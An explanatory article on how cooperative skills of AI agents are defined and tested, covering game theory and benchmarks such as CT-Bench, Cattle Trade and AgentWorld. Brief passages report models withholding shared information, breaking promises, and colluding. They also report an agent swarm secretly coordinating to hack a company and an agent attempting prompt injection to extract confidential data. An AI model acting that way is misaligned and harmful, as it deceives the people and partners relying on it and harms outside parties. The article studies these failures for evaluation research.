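# Cooperative competencies in multi-agent tasks: what they demand of an AI and how they are tested

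## What is cooperative competence, and what kinds of situation call for it?

Cooperative competence is an agent's ability to reach outcomes that benefit both itself and others. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot, or a program that runs on a large language model (software that learned to handle language from huge amounts of text). Research on cooperative competence draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in one environment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued for making cooperative competence a research field. Many of AI's best-known successes had come in chess, Go and two-player poker, which give a program no opportunity to cooperate.

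For example, two delivery firms, Amber and Birch, might share a loading dock that holds one lorry at a time, and each might leave its scheduling to an AI agent. A company called Chain already sells freight brokers a similar agent, which negotiates rates with carriers within limits the brokers set and passes everything else to a person, according to FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'*.

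Running the dock well takes six skills, or cooperative competencies. Only Amber's agent knows that Amber's lorry is stuck in traffic, so it has to communicate the delay in terms the other firm's software will interpret the same way. If the link between them fails, the agents have to coordinate without it by following the same rule, such as "first booked, first in" or "heaviest load first". Each agent does better if it can model the other and predict whether it will wait. They also have to deal with private information. Birch might win priority by saying that it is carrying frozen fish, but a firm carrying bricks could make the same claim. Even if both agents see that swapping slots would help both firms, they still have to bargain over which firm gains more. Once they have agreed to clear the dock within half an hour, each can gain a little by overrunning, so somebody has to sustain the agreement.

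### The dock as a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much that player values the outcome. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what the agent has seen so far; game theorists usually call this a "strategy". Under partial observation, an agent sees only part of the situation, as when Amber's agent can track its own lorry but not Birch's.

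Suppose there are two slots, early and late, and both firms prefer the early one. Two lorries in the same slot block each other. Amber's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Birch takes early | Birch takes late |
|---|---|---|
| **Amber takes early** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Amber takes late** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. "Amber early, Birch late" is one, because Birch would fall from 1 to 0 by switching, and Amber from 3 to 0. The reverse timetable is another. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from a blocked dock to either timetable is a Pareto improvement, but switching between the timetables is not, since one firm gains 2 and the other loses 2.

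A third equilibrium shows why rational choice alone does not settle the matter. Suppose each agent picks the early slot at random with probability 3/4. Against such a counterpart, going early yields an average of 3 × 1/4 and going late yields 1 × 3/4. Both equal 0.75, so neither agent has a reason to change. But the lorries block each other on ten mornings out of sixteen on average, and each firm averages 0.75, less than the 1 it would get by giving way every day. If the agents could agree to alternate, they would average 2 each. Alternating fits Dafoe and colleagues' definition of cooperation, in which the players take a mutually beneficial set of actions where a worse set was possible.

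### Common interest and mixed motives

If one haulier owned both lorries, the two workable cells would both be 4, 4. That would make the dock a common-interest task, in which all agents receive the same payoff or at least rank the outcomes alike. The agents would have nothing to bargain over and no reason to lie about the fish. They would still have to coordinate, because the two timetables would be equally good and neither agent could tell from the payoffs which one the other had in mind. With two owners, the dock is a mixed-motive task, because the firms agree that blocking is bad but disagree about who should go first. Games of pure conflict are the opposite extreme from common-interest tasks, since one side's gain is always the other's loss and cooperation is impossible.

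Pure conflict is rarer than the history of AI might suggest. With two players, two actions each and payoffs reduced to a ranking from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually creates more common interest, because two players can join forces against the third. This count does not show how often each kind of game occurs in real life, where Dafoe and colleagues offer only their belief that pure conflict is also rare. Their evidence on what researchers study is firmer. In their citation analysis, about 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent work went to studies of conflicting interest, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers.

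The border between common interest and mixed motives is not sharp. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, points out that agents with almost fully aligned goals can still behave as if their motives were mixed when some of them know things that others do not. The course argues for concentrating on mixed motives because firms will want AI agents that work well in fully cooperative settings anyway, so commercial incentives are more likely to drive progress there. This is a fair argument about priorities, though common-interest tasks are less solved than it implies.

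### Two ways of dividing the skills

Dafoe and colleagues group the capabilities needed for cooperation into four categories (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) and use small games to show what each one adds.

Understanding is enough for cooperation when the only obstacle is a lack of knowledge. For example, two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One always prefers problem C, and the other will take either problem as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher does not know the colleague's preference, they may end up on different problems. A flexible researcher who knows it will choose C too.

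In the Stag Hunt, both players know all the payoffs and can still fail to cooperate. Each player scores 1 if both hunt stag and 0 for hunting hare, but loses 1.2 for hunting stag alone, so a player who worries that the partner won't hunt stag will hunt hare. Communication fixes this because announcing "stag" gives the partner a reason to hunt stag, which gives the announcer a reason to do the same.

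Communication alone cannot resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and no message changes that. But if one player could commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other would prefer to cooperate. Institutions are the conventions, norms, contracts and courts that make such commitments possible, often by changing the game through repetition or enforcement.

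The second scheme starts from the agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, which Cecilia Elena Tilli wrote in 2025 from the results of an expert workshop, lists 27 properties that might help predict how interactions between agents turn out. They fall into five clusters:

- fundamental motivational drivers, such as altruism, spite and how heavily the agent discounts the future
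- modelling itself and others
- communication and commitments
- normative intelligence and behaviour, meaning how the agent recognises, follows and enforces norms
- strategic intelligence and behaviour, from computing equilibria to resisting exploitation

Tilli proposes testing such properties one at a time, partly out of doubt that classic games can predict real behaviour. The list of properties includes deception and coerciveness, and Tilli makes no claim about which ones are desirable. A 2026 workshop version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, separates properties that a tester can observe in a single agent from those that appear only when agents interact.

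The six competencies from the loading dock map onto both schemes, though untidily.

| Competency | Place among the four capabilities | Nearest agent properties |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating | Communication | Transparency, credibility, persuasiveness |
| Coordinating | Communication; institutions (as conventions) | Identifying equilibria, normative competence, baseline assumptions |
| Modelling other agents | Understanding | Theory of mind, trustworthiness assessment |
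| Handling private information | Understanding; communication | Transparency, credibility, deception |
| Bargaining | Communication (negotiation); institutions (bargaining) | Pareto improvements, coalition assessment, coerciveness |
| Sustaining cooperation | Commitment; institutions | Trustworthiness, accountability, discount factor, exploitability |

Several rows share entries because the skills themselves overlap. Tilli remarks that credible communication depends largely on being able to model the listener. Bargaining with someone who has secrets also involves handling private information. Commitment has no row of its own because it both makes a promise believable during a bargain and helps ensure that the promise is kept afterwards.

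The six competencies leave out two large subjects: motive and the design of institutions such as voting rules, auctions and reputation systems. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that "changing the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. Omitting institutional design is defensible in a list of skills to test in a single agent, since an institution is mostly a feature of a whole population, but Tilli does count proposing new institutions among an agent's properties. Motives such as altruism or spite are separate from an agent's ability to bargain.

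Other researchers divide the field by what goes wrong. Hammond et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion according to the agents' incentives. *CooperBench* (2026) examined failed attempts by pairs of coding agents to work together, and traced the failures to gaps in communication, commitment and expectation (failing to model what the partner is doing). These gaps were identified from transcripts and match three of the four 2020 headings, which is mild evidence that the headings correspond to something real.

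### Being able to cooperate and tending to

A capability is what an agent can do, while a propensity is what it tends to do. Tilli gives the example of being able to deceive versus being inclined to. The distinction matters for measurement because capabilities and propensities behave differently as they grow.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into a formula. The standard model of a capability gives the chance of success on a task as

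P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the agent's ability, b the task's difficulty, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Success is now likely only when θ lies in an "ideal band" between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A scales the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, θ can never be too high, and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but over-cautious and reckless agents both miss it. Across six families of language models, propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

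The four propensities they tested did not include cooperativeness, but it too can be scored against an ideal range between two extremes. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) does this, with refusing to share work at one extreme and over-accommodating a partner at the other. The right range depends on whose interests one favors. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* observes that most people would choose an assistant that protects their own interests over one that always puts the common good first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw a small example of this tension when Claude agents swapped books on behalf of its staff. The Insider reported in October 2026 that agents told to be as tough as possible did slightly better, while more cooperative ones sometimes knowingly took a worse trade so that everybody got a book.

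*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports an experiment meant to separate ability from willingness. Ten copies of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from other agents to finish their tasks. Agents neither lost nor gained anything by sending a piece, and all had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. In one condition, software answered every request truthfully, so the model only had to ask for pieces and submit its tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9% of the best achievable output in this condition. In another, software made all the requests and the model had to share the pieces. o3 reached 15.2% in that condition, while Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 99.1%.

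Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 could cooperate but mostly did not, and they found explicit reasoning about withholding in the private notes of poorly performing models. Their figures suggest that inability and unwillingness are harder to separate than this implies. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests in ordinary play and reached 50.4% of the ceiling, but fell to 17.2% of the ceiling when software made the requests. Unwillingness is an odd explanation for that drop, because the model had been answering nearly every request. The automated condition may also test whether a model can handle a flood of requests. Whatever the cause, seven of the eight models, all from 2025, finished ordinary play below two thirds of the ceiling, even though helping carried no penalty and every model had the same instructions. This weakens the hope that fully cooperative settings need no special attention.

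Propensity measurements also generalise less well to new settings than capability measurements. When an agent's counterparts belong to other organisations, testers cannot see how they work and have to simulate them, and the simulation may not match what the agent later meets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the mix of counterparts in open environments keeps changing, so propensity test results can become outdated, and that deployers who know little about the conditions ahead have to rely on measuring capability instead.

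### Familiar partners and strangers

A cooperation score therefore always depends on the partner. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) accounts for this in its definition of cooperative intelligence, which requires mutual gains across many environments and with many different co-players.

In self-play, the tester pairs an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. In cross-play, the partner comes from outside the agent's training run. The mildest form uses a partner from a separate run of the same method, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) treats as an easy-to-run substitute for play with humans.

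The gap is easiest to see in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own and give each other hints, for a maximum score of 25. Agents that train together invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that means "play your leftmost card", which fails with a partner who hasn't learned the code. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, agents trained with the Other-Play method scored 23.98 in self-play, with the partners they trained with, and 17.36 in cross-play, with partners trained separately. Agents trained with the paper's own method, which discourages such codes, scored 20.52 and 20.41. Testing only in self-play would therefore favor the Other-Play agents, even though they do worse with unfamiliar partners.

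Language models may suffer less from this, plausibly because they all learned from human writing. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 at Hanabi when playing with copies of itself, o4-mini averaged 11.3 with copies of itself, and teams mixing the two scored in between. A single pairing of two models is weak evidence for a general claim. When players' interests conflict, self-play also misleads, because the opponent improves along with the agent. In *SocialGym* (2026), models played Werewolf, where a hidden minority tries to outlast the villagers. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models and 37% against GPT-5-mini villagers.

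### The same skills turned against others

Suppose Amber and Birch become very good at sharing the dock and use that skill to book every slot between them, so that a third firm, Cedar, never gets in. They have cooperated by the definition above, since both are better off, though Cedar is not. Dafoe and colleagues call this exclusion. They call it collusion when it undermines competition that serves the public, as when sellers fix a price.

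Each competency can also be used to harm others. An agent that understands how quickly Birch's fish will spoil knows how effective a threat to block the dock would be. An agent that learns to send messages others find honest also learns to lie well, and a device that makes promises credible can make threats credible too. A single tendency can help or harm cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, because punishing defectors can sustain an agreement or prolong a feud. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

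*Colosseum* (2026) offers a way to define the harmful case, using a weight, λ, for how far a subgroup pursues its own joint goal at the expense of the whole group's. One value of λ comes from the agents' instructions and another from their messages to each other. If the first is zero and the second is above zero, the subgroup is colluding without being told to.

Dafoe and colleagues still expect large, widely spread gains in cooperative competence to do more good than harm. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They concede that much depends on who gets the skills, which matters if wealthier users can afford stronger negotiating agents. They also suggest that skill at cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and not binding, probably favours cooperation, because a listener can always ignore the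 channel. That last step looks doubtful for language models, because a model may have to read a message before deciding whether to ignore it, and by then the message may already have influenced it. The Insider reports that in a series of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, one agent tried to extract confidential information through a prompt injection, a message with hidden instructions meant to change the receiving model's behaviour.

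## How can one task require several cooperative competencies at once?

Running the loading dock well takes all six competencies, sometimes within one morning. A tester can measure them with a suite of tasks that each isolate one or two, or with a single task that an agent can only do well by using many of them together.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses a suite of 65 tasks, called HiddenBench, to isolate the skill of pooling facts that different agents hold. In one task, four agents choose between a hill, a town and a city as a place of refuge. All four know the same seven facts, which make the hill look like a poor choice. Each agent also holds one fact that the others lack: the river is almost level with the bridge to the city, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading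 for the tunnel to the town, and a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the hill. The agents all want the right answer and have nothing to trade, so a wrong answer has few possible causes. Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, groups got 30.1% right on average, while single agents that held all the facts got 80.7%.

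A suite cannot show how the skills interfere with each other. Amber's agent communicates well if it reports that its lorry badly needs the early slot, but the same report shows Birch how much it could charge for giving way. An agent could pass a communication test and a bargaining test and still misjudge how much to disclose when both skills matter, a choice it faces only in a combined task. Some collections fall between the two designs, such as Melting Pot, a set of game worlds for groups of learning agents, and the Concordia contest for language-model agents. They contain many scenarios, each of which requires more than one skill.

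### A board game with adjustable rules

*The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) introduced Colored Trails, a board game that researchers at Harvard and Bar-Ilan University designed for people and computer agents to play together. Each player has a piece on a board of coloured squares and a stock of coloured chips, and gives up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. Players usually lack some of the chips they need to reach the goal, so they have to get them from each other. A square represents a subtask, and a chip represents a resource or skill that the subtask requires.

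The game is really a family of games. Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2005), in *Colored Trails*, list what a tester can adjust: the number of players, how much of the board and of each other's chips they see, how they score, which messages they can send, and whether their agreements bind them. Grosz and colleagues used one of these settings to control how far the players' interests overlapped:

score = own result + w × (average result of the other players)

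The parameter w sets how much of a stake players have in each other's success. At zero they have none, and raising w moves the game towards common interest. Students played four-player games in which they could see each other's chips, on a board where everyone needed somebody else's chip. An average of 2.44 players reached the goal when w was 0, and 3.30 when it was 0.1.

Game theory predicts that nobody will hand over a chip when w is zero, deals are unenforceable and the game has a fixed end. The students did much better, with an average of 2.53 out of four reaching the goal on the same board when chips were hidden and w was zero. For programs written by other students, the average was only 1.2, although both people and programs had a tool that found routes for them. Programs and people sent similar numbers of chips on average, but a smaller share of the programs sent any. On a second board,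 where one player could finish without help, 81% of the programs in that role exchanged no chips, compared with 11% of the people.

### The arithmetic of a small board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) presents CT-Bench, a descendant of Colored Trails built for language models. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4×4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those two corners are green, and of the other 14 squares, seven are red and seven are blue. Each player begins with 16 chips, two green and 14 of its own colour. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't scores nothing.

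The shortest route takes six moves, three across and three down, and so costs six chips. That leaves ten:

20 + 5 × (16 − 6) = 70

Two players can therefore score at most 140 between them. Trading only moves chips between players, so it can change who ends up with them and whether both players finish, but not this maximum.

Suppose Red has a six-move route made up of red squares and the green goal, while Blue's best route also takes six moves but crosses one red square. Red can score 70 without help. Blue has no red chips, so it scores 0 unless Red gives it one.

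| What Blue pays for one red chip | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 |
| 1 blue chip | 70 | 70 |
| 2 blue chips | 75 | 65 |
| 10 blue chips and 1 green | 120 | 20 |

Red gains nothing from a one-for-one swap, since it still finishes with ten chips. If Blue gives two chips for one, Red finishes with eleven and Blue with nine, and both are better off than without a deal. Both also benefit if Blue gives any larger number up to eleven, which would leave Blue at the goal with no chips. The total is 140 for each of these trades, so the players have to bargain over which one to make.

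Small changes to the board alter what Red should notice. If its only all-red route took eight moves, Red would score 60 on its own, and a one-for-one swap that opened a six-move route would gain it 10 points.

### Changing one rule at a time

On the simplest CT-Bench boards, both players can finish without each other's help. Wyse and colleagues call these boards "independent" and use them to check that a model can follow the rules and move efficiently. The boards require no cooperative competence, so they are a good starting point for adding demands one at a time.

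Players who depend on each other need to communicate and coordinate. On CT-Bench's mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other and scores 0 without them. Swapping two red chips for two blue ones raises both players' scores from 0 to 70. One of them has to propose a trade with the right colours and numbers, and they have to settle on routes that the traded chips will cover. Bargaining matters less here because neither player can score without a trade.

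Bargaining becomes central when the players have unequal outside options, meaning what each would get without an agreement. On CT-Bench's asymmetric boards, as in the example above, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips. Red has to recognise how strong its position is, and Blue has to offer Red enough to make helping worthwhile.

When payment is delayed, players also have to sustain cooperation. Under a rule called Pay-for-Partner, each player promises to pay for some of the other's future moves instead of swapping chips, and can refuse when the moment comes. Suppose each has promised to pay for two squares, and both squares next to the goal are red. Red can use Blue's help early on and then refuse to pay for Blue's second-to-last step. Refusing saves Red one chip, so Red scores 75 instead of 70, while Blue drops from 70 to 0. Economists call this a hold-up problem.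 In CT-Bench, players in control of such a bottleneck broke their promise about 30% of the time. People also break agreements. In a version of Colored Trails described in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2010), players transferred chips themselves after agreeing a deal, and people on average left their counterparts with 49% of the score that full delivery would have brought.

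Hiding chips or goals creates private information. If Red can't see Blue's chips, it doesn't know how desperate Blue is, and Blue has a reason not to tell. Wyse and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by hiding each player's position, goal, chips and best route from the other during negotiation. On asymmetric boards, Red secured a net 12.9 points from the resulting contract when it could see Blue's situation and 5.1 when it could not. Some players can also have more information than others. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a three-player version in which two players make rival offers to a third without seeing each other's chips, so each has to guess what the other can offer. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes a version with a revelation phase before the bargaining, which directly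 tests how an agent handles private information.

Grosz and colleagues also had another reason to hide chips in most of their games. Players who can see everything can calculate how each exchange would affect every score. Helping then becomes a calculation about points, and the tester can no longer observe helpfulness as a separate trait.

Without chat, players have to rely on conventions. Suppose they can send chips but not messages, and all chips arrive at the same moment. Two players who each need two chips could both send two, but this works only if both follow the same unspoken rule about fair exchange. If they can still make formal offers, they have to infer each other's intentions from those offers.

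An agent facing an unknown counterpart has to model it, because the counterpart can greatly affect the outcome. With delayed payment and mutual dependence, GPT-4.1 averaged 60.9 points against copies of itself. Playing as Red, it averaged 69.5 against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.0 against Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B, which rejected its offers and broke all 31 promises it made to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 kept 78% of its own promises to Haiku and 27% of those to Qwen, so its reliability depended partly on its partner.

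Adapting this way can raise an agent's score. Gal and colleagues built an agent that estimated how helpful and reliable each counterpart was and set its own cooperativeness toward each one separately. They entered it in 5,040 four-player games with hidden chips and unenforceable deals. It averaged 170.6 points with cooperative counterparts and 142.5 with uncooperative ones, while the counterparts themselves averaged 114.8 and 98.2, respectively.

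### What contracts add

CT-Bench has one more adjustable rule, which lets the players write a contract before they move. They have eight turns to agree on one, and a judge model, Qwen-3-235B, helps to record or apply it. Wyse and colleagues compared three types:

- In a coded tile contract, the players agree who will pay for which squares. The judge turns the deal into code, and each payment then happens automatically. A player that can't pay scores 0.
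- In a plain-language tile contract, the negotiation itself serves as the contract, and the judge reads it before each move to decide whether the deal covers that move.
- In a points contract, each player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal, which gives both a stake in the other's success.

Six models played on 80 boards (20 independent, 20 mutually dependent and 40 asymmetric), each against a copy of itself. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, all since overtaken by newer releases. They were prompted to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. The prompt also included the best route for each player, so that the test would depend less on route-finding.

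| Payment | Contract | Share of the 140 points | Both players finish | Both beat playing alone (asymmetric boards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Delayed | Coded tile | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Delayed | Plain-language tile | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Delayed | Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Immediate | None | 81% | 65% | 20% |
| Immediate | Coded tile | 84% | 71% | 17% |
| Immediate | Plain-language tile | 73% | 53% | 13% |
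| Immediate | Points | 82% | 66% | 26% |

The coded tile contract raised the joint score by 12 percentage points when payment was delayed, but by only 3 when players exchanged chips immediately. This roughly fits the idea that the contract helps mainly by preventing broken promises, since immediate trades leave little room for them. Without a contract, the models broke 32% of their delayed promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. In the mismatched pairing of GPT-4.1 as Red and Qwen-3-30B as Blue, the coded contract raised the two scores from 0.0 and 8.0 to 54.0 and 47.2.

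Plain-language contracts led to worse results than no contract, but not because the agents negotiated worse terms. On mutually dependent boards, tile contracts of both types covered about 2.6 squares per game, while the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to arrange the rest during play. Players with plain-language contracts seem to have treated these incomplete agreements as complete. Under delayed payment, they proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game, against 3.0 for players with coded contracts, and cited the contract as a reason for 94% of their refusals to trade, against 74%. Both players finished in 46% of these games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded one.

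On the asymmetric boards (last column of the table), with delayed payment and no contract, none of the six models ever found a deal that left both players better off than playing alone. With immediate trading, they did so 20% of the time, ranging from 7% for GPT-4.1 to 42% for Llama Maverick. One possible reason is that immediate trading lets Blue pay two chips for one. Under Pay-for-Partner, Blue can repay Red only by covering a blue square, or the green goal, on Red's route, and an all-red route has no blue squares. To reach 75, Red might have to give up its safe route for one that crosses two blue squares and get Blue to pay for both. Coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score on asymmetric boards by 68% but brought Red no significant gain. Wyse and colleagues explain this result similarly, suggesting that Red had to work out the contract and the new route together.

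The type of contract also affected how the players divided the gains. Coded tile contracts gave both sides the same number of squares on 49% of asymmetric boards, despite Red's stronger position. In 39% of the points contracts on such boards, only one side could receive anything. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red first demanded 20 points for its help and settled for 18, giving nothing in return.

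Most of these results come from a single run per board, so the evidence is limited. Wyse and colleagues repeated the GPT-4.1 games five times, and the ranking of the contract types stayed the same. Differences between boards were about twice as large as differences between runs on the same board.

### Auctions, bluffs and bargaining in one game

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) goes further in combining skills. It adapts a 1985 card game in which players collect sets of four animals over 50 to 60 turns. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets worth a total of 1,250 score 3,750, while two sets worth a total of 1,800 score 3,600.

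On each turn, a player either auctions a new card or challenges a rival who holds an animal the player also has. The auctioneer can sell to the highest bidder or pay that bidder the amount of the bid and keep the card. In a challenge, the challenger puts money cards face down. The rival can take the money unseen and give up the animals, or make a hidden counter-offer. If the rival makes a counter-offer, the players swap offers and whoever offered more wins the contested cards. Some money cards are worth zero and are only for bluffing.

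The skills depend on each other because players use the same money for auctions and challenges. A player who overpays in an auction has less money to back a later challenge and has made the seller richer. To judge whether a face-down offer is a bluff, a player must estimate the challenger's cash, which requires having followed the earlier auctions.

Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven low-cost language models and three simple coded agents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first, winning 72.9% of its games in the main ranking. TrackerAgent, a short set of rules that records every card and payment it can observe, estimates each rival's money and bids just above it, came second. It ranked above the other six models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models' prompts contained the same observable information.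 Another coded agent, which only chases nearly complete sets, ranked above five of the seven models.

Some of the models' mistakes were basic. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite once challenged a rival for a goose when it had no money cards left and the rival could win with a 10-coin counter-offer. DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. Raising its own bid is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems, because the coded agents also raised their own standing bids more than half the time and the auction rules partly encourage it.

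Müller and Müller conclude that the models probably have the individual skills but fail to integrate them reliably. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't test the same models on each skill separately. A model that bids more money than it holds, for example, may just have added up its cards wrong. They acknowledge that the coded agents work with exact figures while the models have to extract theirs from text. The models also ran at low reasoning effort, and the strongest models of 2026 weren't included. The game is also limited as a test of cooperation, because the agents can't chat and the ranking rewards finishing ahead of the others. It therefore measures how well rivals bargain with and model each other more than how well they pursue joint gains.

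### Checking that a skill is needed

A task can appear to need a skill that agents can do without. Researchers can test this by removing either the need for the skill or the means of using it, and seeing whether scores change.

For communication, this means removing the message channel. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in an online role-playing world with 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents. In a typical task, miners dig ore, a smelter turns it into bars and smiths forge weapons. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and the messages it receives. The study compared six conditions, and Gemini 3 Flash played in all but the random one.

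| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| No messages, but a shared plan written by people | 17.6% |
| No messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team play | 52.0% |
| One agent reads all messages and coordinates the team | 60.0% |

Silence cut the success rate by more than half, so communication mattered in most of these tasks. The percentages for random play, silence and the single agent correspond to 2, 8 and 10 tasks out of 35, which suggests they come from a smaller set than the 100 tasks used for ordinary play. Ordinary play scored 54.3% on a 35-task subset, so the conclusion still holds. The gap between silence with and without a plan may be only two tasks, which is probably too small to mean much.

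The single-agent result is harder to interpret. Shu and colleagues treat the low score as confirmation that the tasks need several coordinating agents. But each agent takes one action per round and the number of rounds is limited, so a lone agent may fail because it runs out of rounds. The lone agent also solved more than a quarter of the tasks, so those tasks can be done without cooperation when one agent has all the roles.

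*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) removed communication, memory and reasoning in turn, and found that losing communication hurt coordination most in both models tested.

Removing a channel to test whether a task requires communication can also give a false negative. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives an example in which one agent knows what type of connector a job requires and another knows which type has arrived. If there are two equally likely types and the agents exchange only their estimates of the chance of a match, both will report 50% whatever they have seen. Removing that channel would not hurt their performance, even though the task requires communication, because they need to share the connector type instead.

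To check whether a task depends on sharing private information, researchers can give every agent all the facts. Li and colleagues used this check to select tasks for HiddenBench. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and copies of GPT-4.1 then attempted them before any discussion. The researchers kept the 57 tasks that agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. Giving people all the facts also shows how much of a failure has causes other than poor sharing. On three of the HiddenBench tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it, and only 60.4% when they had every fact.

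To test a skill that depends on the partner, the tester can script that partner, as Yadav and colleagues did when they used software to separate asking for information from sharing it. Grosz and colleagues used this method in 2004, with scripted Colored Trails players at three levels of generosity. On the board where everyone needed help, all four players reached the goal when they all used the most generous script, and none did when they all used the script that never gave chips away. Student-written programs were also tested on a board with one self-sufficient player. They averaged 70 points when grouped with copies of themselves and 198 when grouped with three of the most generous scripted players. Since the programs were the same in both groups, most of the difficulty they had with copies of themselves came from their partners. The generous players' score fell from 223 to 169 in the mixed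 groups, which was still far above the programs' 70.

### The difficulty of tracing a failure

Suppose a task needs six skills, and an agent gets each of them right nine times out of ten, independently of the others. It will succeed on 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of attempts. An agent that is perfect at five skills and fails at the sixth 47% of the time will get about the same score, although its developers would need to fix only that one skill.

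Reading the transcripts doesn't always show whether a model is bargaining well or misreading the board. In one CT-Bench negotiation on a mutually dependent board, GPT-4.1 as Red offered Blue a red chip to enter a blue square. Blue, played by another copy of GPT-4.1, pointed out the mistake, then claimed it could reach the goal alone by a longer route, which is impossible on such a board. The claim may have been a bluff, which would be a sensible bargaining tactic, or a miscount, which would mean Blue had failed to read a 4×4 map even though its prompt contained the best route.

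High scores can be just as ambiguous. When payment was delayed and there were no contracts, Llama Maverick had the highest joint score of any model, at 97% of the maximum. But in the version with immediate trading, both Llama models made far more trades that could not benefit them than the other models did, despite instructions to be selfish. Part of Maverick's success may therefore reflect generosity, which works well when it plays a copy of itself but might not against a tougher counterpart.

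Some of the skills a combined task needs aren't cooperative. When Shu and colleagues withheld the documents that explained recipes and resource locations, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 54.3% to 29.4% on the 35-task subset. If an agent had trouble using those documents, its failures could easily be mistaken for trouble working with its teammates.

Switching rules on and off one at a time narrows down the causes, but it misses effects that depend on two rules together. In CT-Bench, for example, the value of the coded contract depended heavily on whether payment was delayed. Six rules that can each be on or off make 64 versions of a game, and changing one rule at a time from a single starting version covers only seven of them.

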